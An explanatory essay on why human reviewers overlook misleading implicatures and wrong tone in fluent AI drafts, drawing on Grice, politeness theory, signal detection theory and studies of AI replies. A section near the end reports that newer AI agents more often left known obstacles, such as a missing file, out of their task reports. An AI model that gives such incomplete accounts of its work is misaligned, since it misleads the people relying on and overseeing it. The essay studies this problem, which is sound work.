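# Why human reviewers miss pragmatic and tonal errors in fluent AI writing

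## What pragmatic and tonal errors are, and what it means to miss one

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey by using words in a particular situation, beyond the words' literal meaning. A pragmatic error is a fault in what a message conveys or does in its context, and a message can contain one even if every statement in it is true. These errors matter more in practice now that people have language models (AI systems that produce text) draft their emails, letters and customer replies. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, who reads a draft before it goes out or rates it so that developers can evaluate or train the system. A common worry is that reviewers catch wrong figures and bad grammar far more reliably than a misleading hint or a cold tone, and that good prose is part of the reason.

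### A reply to a colleague

Suppose an office worker has been away for her father's funeral. She writes to her manager, whom she has known for years: "I'm back Monday. Some of the budget tables may still have errors." In the meantime a colleague has corrected every one of the tables, and the manager knows it. He asks an AI system for a reply and gets this:

> Thank you for reaching out. I am sorry for your loss. Some of the tables have been corrected. Please confirm your return date in writing.

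If the manager checks the facts, he will find nothing wrong. All of the tables have been corrected, so it is true that some have. The loss is real, and a thank-you and a request can't be true or false. The grammar and spelling are perfect, and if he skims for politeness, he will find thanks, condolences and a "please".

The employee opens the reply on Sunday evening. Its first fault is that it falsely suggests some of the tables are still wrong, so she may come in early on Monday to hunt for errors that no longer exist. The second is the opening line, which is what customer service staff write to strangers with a ticket number. To someone who has just buried her father, it reads like a form letter, and it makes the condolence after it read like one too. This is a tonal error, meaning that the wording carries an attitude or a level of formality that does not suit the occasion. The last line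 is worse, because it formally demands a return date she has already given in writing. That treats a close colleague as a stranger whose word needs documenting, and it suggests that nobody took in the first sentence of her message. This is a relational misreading, in which the wording assumes the wrong closeness, rank or obligation between two people.

The categories overlap, and the coldness of the first line is hard to separate from the distance of the last. All the faults depend on facts outside the text. Without the funeral, the years of acquaintance and the finished tables, the same four sentences would be an adequate reply to a contractor. Given those facts, the manager would have done better to write something like: "So sorry about your dad. The tables are all fixed, so don't give them a thought. See you Monday."

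### How a true sentence misleads

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study systematically how people mean more than they say. He called what a speaker suggests without saying it an implicature. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The second speaker doesn't mention milk, but any competent English speaker understands that there is none in the house and that there soon will be.

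Grice's explanation starts from what he named the cooperative principle: people shape their contributions to fit the accepted purpose of the exchange, and their listeners count on it. Under the principle he placed four groups of maxims, which Davies sets out in full:

- **Quantity:** be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- **Quality:** do not state what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
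- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief.

Every sentence in the AI draft satisfies the maxim of Quality, which is all that a fact check covers. But the draft fails on Quantity, because the manager knows that all the tables are right and the employee needs to know it, while "some" gives her less information than that.

Linguists call this suggestion a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" are weaker and stronger terms on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* article quotes and then criticises the standard derivation, which applies to the reply as follows. The manager wrote "some" when he could just as easily have written "all", which would have told her more. If all the tables were correct, a cooperative manager would have said so. He also did nothing to stop her from inferring that some were not. Therefore,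 not all of the tables are correct.

Every step is reasonable, but the conclusion is false. According to the article, when an implicature of this kind is false, the statement is misleading but still true and linguistically flawless. In its example, a friend asks a woman whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." If she does have to work but knows she is going to the party anyway, she has misled her friend without making a false statement.

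A writer can cancel a scalar implicature. "Some of the tables have been corrected; in fact, all of them have" is a little odd but not contradictory, which is the usual evidence that "not all" is not part of the literal meaning of "some". Context can also cancel an implicature or change which one arises. If someone asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and hears "Some athletes smoke", the natural reading is that the speaker does not know about the rest. The employee might similarly think that her manager has seen a few corrected tables and does not know about the others, in which case she would still be wrong and might still come in early.

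Text written by a language model can carry implicatures, even though Grice was describing something speakers do on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes implicatures that belong to a speaker on one occasion, as with "I have to work", from those that attach to a form of words by custom. A person who uses "some" without realising what it commonly suggests can therefore mislead others by accident. A manager who sends the draft unread, or checks only whether it is true, is in the same position. The employee will take the words as the manager's, and she can receive the suggestion even if nobody intended it.

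A text can also imply something through what it omits. In Grice's classic case, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy. A reviewer who checks the letter line by line will find two pleasant, accurate statements and may miss that implication.

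The most relevant of several serious objections to Grice's theory is that its derivation also predicts implicatures that people rarely convey. "Several athletes smoke", like "all athletes smoke", is more informative than "some athletes smoke", but people who say "some" rarely suggest that "several" would be false. The same reasoning gives the right answer only for "all". The philosopher Wayne Davis, among others, has therefore argued that many implicatures rest on convention and that the derivation merely rationalises them afterwards. For practical purposes, nobody disputes that "some" can suggest "not all", but the objection implies that a reviewer can't find all the implicatures of a draft by applying four maxims mechanically. The reviewer also has to know how people take such words in that setting.

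Reviewers may also find implicatures hard to inspect because they process them so smoothly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* article observes that people process implicatures constantly and are mostly unaware of doing so. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" simply closes it. Whether this processing takes measurable time and effort is a separate question, which psychologists have tested. A manager who already knows that the tables are finished may read "some", interpret the sentence in light of what he knows, and move on.

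### Tone, rank and distance

Grice used the word "implicature" only for propositions that a speaker conveys by stating something else. The last line of the draft, however, is a request, and it mainly conveys an attitude towards the person who receives it. The standard tool for analysing faults of that kind is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, which builds on Grice's work.

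Its central idea is face, the public self-image that everyone in a conversation wants to keep. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without other people imposing. Many perfectly ordinary acts threaten one or the other: criticism threatens positive face, a request threatens negative face, and a refusal can damage both. Speakers therefore soften these acts, and the theory includes a rough sum for how much softening an act needs:

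weight of the threat = distance + power + imposition

Distance is how socially remote the two people are from each other. Power is how much the hearer has over the speaker. Imposition is how much the act asks of the hearer, by the standards of their culture. When the sum of the three is small, people speak plainly. As it grows, they turn to friendly or formal politeness, then to hints, and finally to silence. These quantities have no units, so the sum can only rank cases.

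For the manager and his colleague, the total is about as low as it gets in an office. They have known each other for years, she has little power over him, and a return date is a trivial thing to ask for, especially since she has already supplied it. "See you Monday" would be entirely polite. The draft is worded as if the total were high, and recipients can infer the terms from the wording. When neither rank nor the size of the request explains the formality, a reader will look to the remaining term, distance. She may conclude that he thinks of her as a stranger, or that the request is more serious than it looks and someone in personnel is building a file on her absence.

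*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) defines its subject broadly enough to include both friendliness and formality. This helps explain how the draft can be full of polite phrases and still be wrong. It is formal with someone who was owed friendliness, and more formal courtesy ("Kindly confirm at your earliest convenience") would make it worse.

Other scholars have disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that their model holds for all cultures, and there is evidence from AI output that general markers of politeness do not guarantee the right behaviour in a particular one. Persian has a custom called taarof, a ritual of offers and refusals in which the appropriate answer is often the opposite of the direct one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models on taarof in which a standard metric scored 84.5% of a model's responses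 as polite, but only 41.7% were right for the culture. The test did not measure what human reviewers notice, but a reviewer who looks only for courteous wording would miss the same kind of error.

### Two meanings of "fluent"

The suspicion that fluent writing hides these errors is hard to test as it stands, because "fluent" has two meanings.

A text has text fluency if it is grammatical, idiomatic and well connected. Text fluency comes close to what linguists call formal competence, the ability to produce correct sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast this with functional competence, the ability to handle what an utterance means in a specific context. High text fluency is compatible with poor functional competence, and the AI draft shows both.

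Processing fluency is a reader's sense that something is easy to take in. Text fluency contributes to it, but so do many things unrelated to the quality of the writing, such as clear print, strong contrast between ink and background, a rhyme, or having met the statement before. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to judge a statement true when these things make it easier to process. If the manager's reply were printed in pale grey on white, its processing fluency would drop but its text fluency would stay the same. An old friend's note with half the verbs missing, on the other hand, may be effortless to read for the one person who knows what it is about.

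The difference matters because the suspicion holds only if well-formed text feels easy to read, that ease makes the reviewer check less closely, and the looser checking lets through pragmatic errors in particular. An experiment that varies the typeface bears on the second of these steps but not the first.

Polish is different again. It consists of correct grammar, tidy formatting and professional wording. A reader may infer from it that the author took care or that the work is complete. This is an inference about where the text came from, and a reviewer could make it even about a dense contract that was no pleasure to read.

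### What counts as a miss

To measure how often reviewers miss these errors, researchers usually use signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence. When a message is faulty, reporting an error is a hit and passing the message is a miss. When a message is sound, reporting an error is a false alarm and passing the message is a correct rejection. Two rates summarize these four outcomes: H, the share of faulty messages that the reviewer reports, and F, the share of sound messages that the reviewer reports. The miss rate is 1 − H.

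The theory supposes that every message leaves the reviewer with some degree of feeling that something is off. Faulty messages produce more of this feeling on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some sound messages seem odd and some faulty ones seem fine. The reviewer reports an error whenever the feeling passes a certain level. So two separate things determine the hit rate: how far apart the faulty and the sound messages lie in the reviewer's mind, which is sensitivity, and how much evidence the reviewer wants before speaking up, which is the criterion. The formulas for them, in the form that *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), a neuroscience paper, uses, are

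d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty messages from sound ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting messages through, a negative c means the reviewer leans towards reporting them, and a c of 0 means no leaning either way.

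Suppose Reviewer A flags 60% of faulty messages and 10% of sound ones. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. Reviewer B flags 85% of faulty messages and 30% of sound ones, so d′ is about 1.56 and c is about −0.26. The table also shows the expected results for each reviewer on 1,000 messages, 100 of which contain an error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
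|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.53 | about 1.56 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.51 | about −0.26 |
| Errors caught, of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Errors missed, of 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Sound messages flagged, of 900 | 90 | 270 |

A misses well over twice as many errors as B because A wants more evidence before objecting. The two are equally good at telling errors from acceptable writing. A might therefore only need permission to raise doubts, and lessons in pragmatics would be the wrong remedy.

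Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' criterion. That finding led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. Radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays also differed partly in their criteria, so the profession began reviewing all the images once with a low threshold and then re-examining the positive ones with a high threshold. Because these tasks are very different from noticing that an email sounds cold, the method of separating sensitivity from criterion can be applied to tone more safely than the findings can.

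Simple accuracy hides the distinction. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) shows this with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before but also claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another person's figures are 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Reviewers' accuracy also depends on prevalence, the share of messages that contain an error. If half of all messages are faulty, reviewer B is slightly more accurate than reviewer A, at 77.5% against 75%. If a tenth are faulty, A is more accurate, at 87% against 71.5%. Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of item. A study that shows reviewers only faulty messages cannot distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one who objects to everything.

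The measures have limits. d′ is independent of the criterion only if the feeling of wrongness is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of message, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. It probably is for pragmatic errors, which range from glaring to barely perceptible. We also can't tell from a miss what the reviewer was thinking. The manager may never have noticed the "some", or he may have noticed it and decided that it didn't matter, which is known as pragmatic tolerance. It can also be hard to establish that a message is faulty. Researchers can check a budget figure against the budget, but the best authority on tone is probably the recipient, whose judgment most studies don't collect.

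### The claim in five premises

The claim that reviewers systematically miss pragmatic and tonal errors because the prose is fluent consists of five premises.

1. AI systems make these errors, and make them often enough to matter in text that is otherwise good.
2. Fluent or polished text lowers the reviewer's scrutiny. This could reduce d′, if reviewers read less closely, or raise c, if they read just as closely but give the text the benefit of the doubt.
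3. Reviewers lack the recipient's view. They do not know what the recipient knows, or do not feel what she would feel, so that faulty and sound messages look alike to them and d′ falls.
4. Reviewers notice some errors and do not report them, which shows up mainly as a higher c.
5. The conditions of review, such as long queues of drafts in which errors are rare, add further misses.

If the first premise is false, there are no errors to miss. If it is true, any one of the other four would be enough to produce misses. Only the second concerns fluency, so a high miss rate alone is not evidence that fluency is to blame. If the second were false and the third true, reviewers would overlook the same errors in clumsy drafts as in elegant ones, and making the prose rougher would not help. The second premise needs a separate test that puts the same pragmatic error in a fluent and a less fluent version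 of the same message, and also shows reviewers messages without errors.

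## The pragmatic and tonal errors that AI systems make

This section covers the errors that language models make in their own writing. Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise a misleading hint or a rude request in someone else's text, but that is a different ability. A model could pass such a test and still open a condolence letter with "Thank you for reaching out". The most detailed measurements of what models write come from systems that developers have since replaced, and the results for models released in late 2026 are rougher.

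### Ritual politeness in Persian

Taarof, the Persian ritual of offers and refusals, is a good test of what models write. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. A foreign passenger might thank the driver warmly and get out, and the driver would lose his fare even though the passenger had said nothing false or rude.

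*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) turned situations like this into TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in academic and cultural writing, wrote 100 scenarios from them, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce variations, and had five native speakers check the results. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to answer in character. Custom calls for taarof in 70% of the scenarios, and it would be out of place in the other 30%. For instance, if an employee offers the chief executive a special tea from the employee's own culture, a ritual refusal could seem disrespectful.

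The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a variant of Llama 3 that its developers had tuned on Persian text. GPT-4 marked the answers by checking whether each one matched the expected behaviour, which the researchers supplied for every scenario, so marking did not require knowledge of the custom. On a sample of 50 answers, it agreed with the researchers 94% of the time, so marking errors can't explain gaps as large as those they found. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of 11: native Persian speakers, heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family while growing up elsewhere), and people with no Iranian background.

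| Share of answers that met the expectation | Custom calls for taarof | Taarof would be out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models (lowest to highest) | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models seem to have failed because they mostly defaulted to answering as a friendly, direct English speaker would, which works only when the situation calls for directness. The non-Iranian participants had almost the same pattern of results, and some of them also took ritual insistence literally. When a host pressed chocolate on a guest, saying "I won't take no for an answer", one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Native speakers gave the expected answer only about 82% of the time, so the models' scores should be compared with that figure, and a few of the models' "errors" may be answers that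 some Iranians would accept.

In one typical failure, Llama 3 plays a student who arrives at a meeting room with a professor. The professor points to the bigger and better chair and says, "Please have a seat." Custom requires the student to leave that chair to the senior person, but Llama 3 answers, "Thank you, professor," with a slight bow. This is a relational misreading because the student takes the professor's chair, ignoring the difference in rank that the respectful words and bow acknowledge.

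A reply that is polite in this way can pass a check even when it is wrong. In this study, as mentioned earlier, 84.5% of Llama 3's answers passed as polite, while 41.7% suited the culture. Politeness was measured with Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text by how polite it is. Even if every appropriate answer was also polite, about 43% of all answers were both polite and wrong, which is at least 73% of the wrong answers. The most common failures were accepting an offer without first refusing it, accepting a compliment, and making a request directly, all of which are good manners in much of the world.

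The benchmark may even be lenient, because it scores whether a reply makes the right move and gives little weight to how. In one scenario, a female colleague offers to share her lunch. GPT-4o declined, explaining that it "must respect the cultural norms here in Iran" and that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". An initial refusal is a normal taarof move, but GPT-4o lectured an Iranian woman about her own country and treated a friendly gesture as improper. In another scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner, and GPT-4o insisted on paying, writing that the man customarily does. The expected behaviour in these scenarios is the same for men and women, and the researchers never told the model that its character was male. They note that a model can arrive at an apparently correct response for an incorrect reason, but in these replies the recipient reads the reason too.

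The models' failure rates depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in the cases that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 13 and Dorna 11. Mentioning Iran in an English prompt had much less effect. When the researchers removed the country, the three larger models scored about the same, and only Llama 3 and Dorna did noticeably worse. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they did not apply when prompted in English.

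Llama 3 also improved with examples and training. On a separate set of 105 scenarios, including twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 37.2% to 57.6% where custom called for taarof. Training with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raised the score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. Its score also rose where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

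These results show that models can make pragmatic errors in courteous, well-formed text, and do so regularly in situations where the literal reply is wrong. They don't give a rate for everyday correspondence, since the researchers chose situations in which a direct style fails. All five models date from 2024, and their developers have released several generations since. The dependence on the prompt is probably the finding that generalizes best. A user who knows the custom can write in Persian or supply examples, but one who doesn't has no reason to do either and is poorly placed to notice that the reply is wrong.

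### Replies to patients

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) examined 201 real AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, taken from a trial at a large academic medical centre in the American Midwest. The medical-records company Epic supplied the tool, which drafts a reply that the clinician can use, edit or ignore. At the time it ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models, so its error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

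The trial team collected the 400 most recent messages to six primary-care clinicians and picked 200 for variety in content, language and complexity. They revised the model's instructions over several rounds and studied the drafts from the last two rounds, which should show the tool at its best. Two physicians coded every draft for strengths and limitations in five areas of medical communication. A draft could have both in the same area, and the physicians skipped an area if the message did not call for it.

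| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 (43.3%) | 35 (17.4%) |
| Gathering information | 43 (21.4%) | 60 (29.9%) |
| Delivering information | 43 (21.4%) | 89 (44.3%) |
| Arranging next steps | 73 (36.3%) | 39 (19.4%) |
| Responding to emotion | 9 (4.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |

(The paper's abstract misprints the last count as 7. Its detailed results list 10 limitations in replies to general messages and 7 in replies to clerical ones, which makes 17 and agrees with the printed 8.5%.)

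Of the drafts, 26.4% showed only strengths and 27.4% only limitations. The remaining 46.3% had both, so they most closely match the text described in the first premise, which has something wrong in it but is otherwise good.

Many of the limitations were not pragmatic errors, though. Information that is simply wrong is a factual error, and a fact check can catch it. Among the 89 drafts that delivered information badly, at least one physician marked 21 as wrong and 32 as mistaken about how the clinic works. But the largest group, 58 drafts, did not address what the patient wanted to know. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood. Every sentence about blood donation could be accurate, and the reply would still break Grice's maxim of Relation. (The groups overlap, and the two physicians did not reconcile these finer judgments, so the counts are approximate.)

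The tool did best at rapport. Half of its replies to general messages contained a suitable expression of respect. Where rapport failed, the draft often used a generic "I understand you are seeking" that did not suit the context, or repeated a phrase from the patient's message while missing the point of the question. The manager's "Thank you for reaching out" is the same sort of tonal error.

The tool had more difficulty with emotion. Few messages called for an emotional response, but the physicians recorded limitations in this area nearly twice as often as strengths. In one case, a patient described a long-standing emotional experience connected with a condition, and the draft did not acknowledge it. Lee and colleagues cite two other studies consistent with this pattern. In the first, physicians rated AI replies above the real ones for communication quality. In the second, which looked at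 emotionally negative messages from patients, the real replies did better on both information and emotion. These tools seem to have been better at general courtesy than at responding to a particular unhappy person.

All these counts are uncertain. The physicians agreed only moderately when they coded separately, even though they had already worked out the categories together on half of the drafts. Their kappa was 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only the patient's message and the draft, without the medical record or earlier correspondence, so they would have missed a reply that contradicted something the doctor had told the patient earlier. Nobody asked the patients, who might have forgiven some of what the physicians marked down.

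On average, the physicians said they would have used at least part of 56.5% of the general drafts and 45.2% of the clerical ones, although about 74% of all drafts had at least one limitation. They would have heavily edited around 45% of the usable general drafts and 32% of the usable clerical ones. Physicians were therefore often willing to use a draft despite its faults, so the quality of their editing matters. Separate experiments have tested whether clinicians correct such drafts in daily work. The clinicians who completed the trial voted unanimously against adopting the tool, partly because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental load.

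The 2026 evidence on the tone of current models is mostly impressions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol in November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the remark and reports that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. The feedback covers far more than tone, and complaints from users who follow AI closely can't replace coded samples. Still, it suggests that a model's manner doesn't automatically improve with its ability to solve problems. OpenAI saw an earlier sign of this in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

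### Context that nobody states

People writing a message leave out what they assume the reader already knows. The employee in the opening example did not write "as you know, we have worked together for six years", and it would have been strange if she had. AI drafts sometimes fail to reflect this shared knowledge.

Lee and colleagues found a few clear cases among the 33 clerical drafts that delivered information badly. Five did not properly account for an understanding that the patient's message implied, and eight made unsuitable assumptions about the clinical context. These are small numbers from an old model, and the errors arose partly because the tool had limited information. It had access to the patient's preferred name, pharmacy and a few other details, such as recent test results for clerical requests, but not to the doctor's notes. Lee and colleagues expect that fuller access to the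 record would remove some of the errors, but it would not remove those in which the patient's message itself contained the clue.

TaarofBench separates these two causes more clearly. Its English scenarios stated that the scene was in Iran, but this made almost no difference for the larger models, which had the relevant fact and did not act on it.

Newer and much stronger models also have trouble with what users leave unsaid, at least in programming. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI-written changes to software are good enough for a project to accept. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, reports from that experience that models struggle to infer what users intend and to "respect unstated constraints", so people have to step in. An unstated constraint might be an unwritten convention for handling errors that every regular contributor follows. Code that ignores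 it can run perfectly and still annoy the people who maintain the project.

In October 2026 the best model on the test, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Such failures could account for many of the lost points. But the scores combine many criteria, including correctness and thoroughness, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, so they don't show how often a model missed an unstated requirement. Cognition's remark about unstated constraints is therefore a practitioner's observation, from a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and it concerns code. It is still relevant to letters and emails, because they require a similar skill in working out what someone wants but has not said. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, describing a model that solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the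 user wanted.

### True reports that leave out the problem

The best evidence on current models concerns omissions. AI systems increasingly work as agents. They carry out long tasks on their own, opening files and running programs, and then report what they did. The person who assigned the task may read only the report.

Suppose the manager asks an agent to add last year's revenue from four regional offices to the annual accounts. The northern office's file is missing. The agent enters the other three and reports:

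> I've added regional revenue to the annual accounts and checked the totals against the source files.

Both statements are true, since the agent did add regional revenue and the totals do match the files it had. But the manager will conclude that the accounts now cover all four offices, because he asked the agent for all four. A cooperative colleague would have told him if one were missing, since that would affect everything he might do with the total. The report mentions no missing office, so he infers that there was none.

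The report breaks the first half of the maxim of Quantity, because it tells the manager less than he needs to know. It satisfies the other maxims, since it is true, relevant, clear and brief. If the agent had written "all four offices", the report would also have broken the maxim of Quality, and a fact check could have found the false statement. Adding one sentence would fix the report: "The northern office's file was missing, so its revenue isn't included."

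OpenAI found omissions of this kind in its own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces a summary of the results that describes these as "known obstacles". The word "known" matters because an agent that leaves out an obstacle it noticed has failed to tell readers something they need, whereas an agent that never noticed the obstacle has failed to check.

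On these two tests, the newer models did worse than the older one, which is the strongest sign that pragmatic errors have not disappeared as models have improved. The comparison shows the direction of change but not what share of reports in everyday use are misleading. It also doesn't show whether models have improved on tone or on implicatures like the one that "some" carries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the longer safety document for the two models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". In everyday use, deception implies an intention to mislead, but a pragmatic error doesn't require one. The manager will draw the same false conclusion whether the agent hid the missing file to make its work look better or just wrote the kind of tidy summary that finished tasks usually get. The cause matters a great deal to developers who want to correct the behaviour, but it makes little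 difference to the accounts.

Brevity is one possible cause. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's guide describes Astra as more concise by default and suggests that developers reconsider old instructions to be concise. The maxim of Quantity requires a writer to say enough but not too much, and a writer who is trying hard not to say too much can easily say too little. It is uncertain whether that happened here, since a model can be brief and still mention the missing file in its first sentence.

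Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. As with taarof, the models could do better than they did by default, provided somebody knew what to ask for.

An omission is also harder to see than the other errors. A careful reader of the reply to the bereaved employee could question the word "some", but the agent's report contains no suspicious word. To find the fault, the manager would have to compare the report with the files or with a record of what the agent did, and a smooth two-clause summary gives him no particular reason to do that.

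## Reading ease and the failure to notice errors of meaning

Since the early 1980s, psycholinguists have studied whether people miss more errors when text is easy to read. In their experiments, people read a sentence containing a wrong word and fail to notice it, even though they know enough to recognize the mistake. These are semantic errors, or faults in literal meaning. The results apply to pragmatic and tonal errors, such as misleading hints and cold openings, only if reviewers overlook them in the same way.

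Ease of reading may lead readers to miss errors of meaning. The argument is that readers do not work out the full meaning of every sentence, but stop when they have understood enough for their purpose. They therefore tend to accept a word that fits the general topic without examining it closely. Readers look closer when something feels wrong, and easy text doesn't produce that feeling, because people take ease as a sign that the material is familiar and in order. There is good evidence for the earlier steps in this argument, but much less for the claim about ease.

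### Good enough for the purpose

*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007), a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, reports that nearly 90% of people answered yes to the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?" A man who has a widow is dead, so he can't marry anyone. The people who answered knew what a widow is and understood the question well enough to have an opinion on it.

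Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues proposed that readers build a representation that is good enough for the task, such as finding out what happens next in a story. On the traditional view, readers retrieve the meaning of each word and fit it into the grammatical structure to get the meaning of the whole, so they should notice when a word is wrong. Anthony Sanford and Simon Garrod suggested that readers miss a wrong word because they first check quickly whether each word belongs in the scene, and may or may not examine it further if it does. In "The judge sentenced the victim to 10 years", "victim" belongs in a courtroom, and everyone knows what judges do. Bohan observes that readers hardly need to see who was sentenced to feel that the statement makes sense.

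Readers can also accept a sentence as grammatical without noticing that it doesn't make sense. For example, people readily accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" as normal English. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* reports that, when asked what it means, people are often surprised to find that they can't say. The sentence starts by comparing numbers of people and ends by comparing trips.

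### The Moses illusion

The Moses illusion takes its name from the standard example, the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson introduced the question in 1981, together with three others like it, and warned participants that some questions might have no proper answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. People miss the error with Moses because he resembles Noah, another Old Testament figure who received commands from God.

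Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice that "Moses" is wrong but politely answer the question the speaker must have meant, as would be expected under Grice's cooperative principle. If so, the illusion would be evidence about manners rather than attention. Their four experiments, with 914 people in total, used multiple-choice questions that always included a "can't be answered" option, so participants could be both cooperative and correct. Participants still chose the tempting answer about half the time in the first two experiments. Ignorance explained little of this. In the second experiment, excluding the questions for which people could not name the right person or thing only reduced the rate from 54% to 52%.

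The other two experiments added a financial incentive. Some students gained 30 cents for every right answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, and could earn up to €12. Out of 20 distorted questions, they gave 7.8 tempting answers on average, compared with 8.9 for unpaid students. But much of the difference came from more "don't know" answers, and the number of correct answers did not reliably change. The unpaid students correctly reported 44% of distorted questions and wrongly reported 11% of sound ones. For the best-paid students, the figures were 46% and 11%. These averages give a d′, signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity, of about 1.1 for both groups. The money made students a little more cautious about answering, but hardly better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. If review works the same way, urging reviewers to try harder will have a similarly modest effect.

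### What happens when readers catch or miss an anomaly

Eye-tracking shows where people pause and what they reread. In Bohan's experiments, participants read short news stories, such as one about a hijacked jet. In one version, the authorities "negotiated" with the hostages, which is wrong because authorities negotiate with the hijackers. In the other, they "communicated" with the hostages, which makes sense. The critical word, "hostages", was the same in both versions, so the word itself could not explain any difference in how people read it.

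When readers noticed an anomaly, their eye movements showed it, though usually after a short delay. In one experiment, they returned to the critical word from later in the text in 37% of cases, compared with 16% in the version without an anomaly. They looked back from the words just after it 50% of the time, compared with 23%. When they missed the anomaly, they looked back from those words 27% of the time, almost the same as when nothing was wrong. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), who used phrases like "tranquillizing stimulants" in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, also found that detection came late and showed in rereading.

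It is less clear whether an anomaly affects readers who miss it. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (Bohan and Sanford, 2008), an eye-tracking study, found that reading was disrupted only when readers consciously reported the anomaly. Another eye-tracking experiment, with true/false statements, found delayed difficulty after missed anomalies as well. Bohan's brain recordings do not settle the question. A word that plainly doesn't fit its sentence normally produces a stronger N400, a negative deflection in the brain's electrical signal, measured at the scalp, about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Hard-to-detect anomalies did not produce this effect even when people caught them. Caught anomalies produced a later, positive wave, which suggests that the word initially seemed to fit. Missed ones produced a weak early negative response, but it did not reappear in a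 replication.

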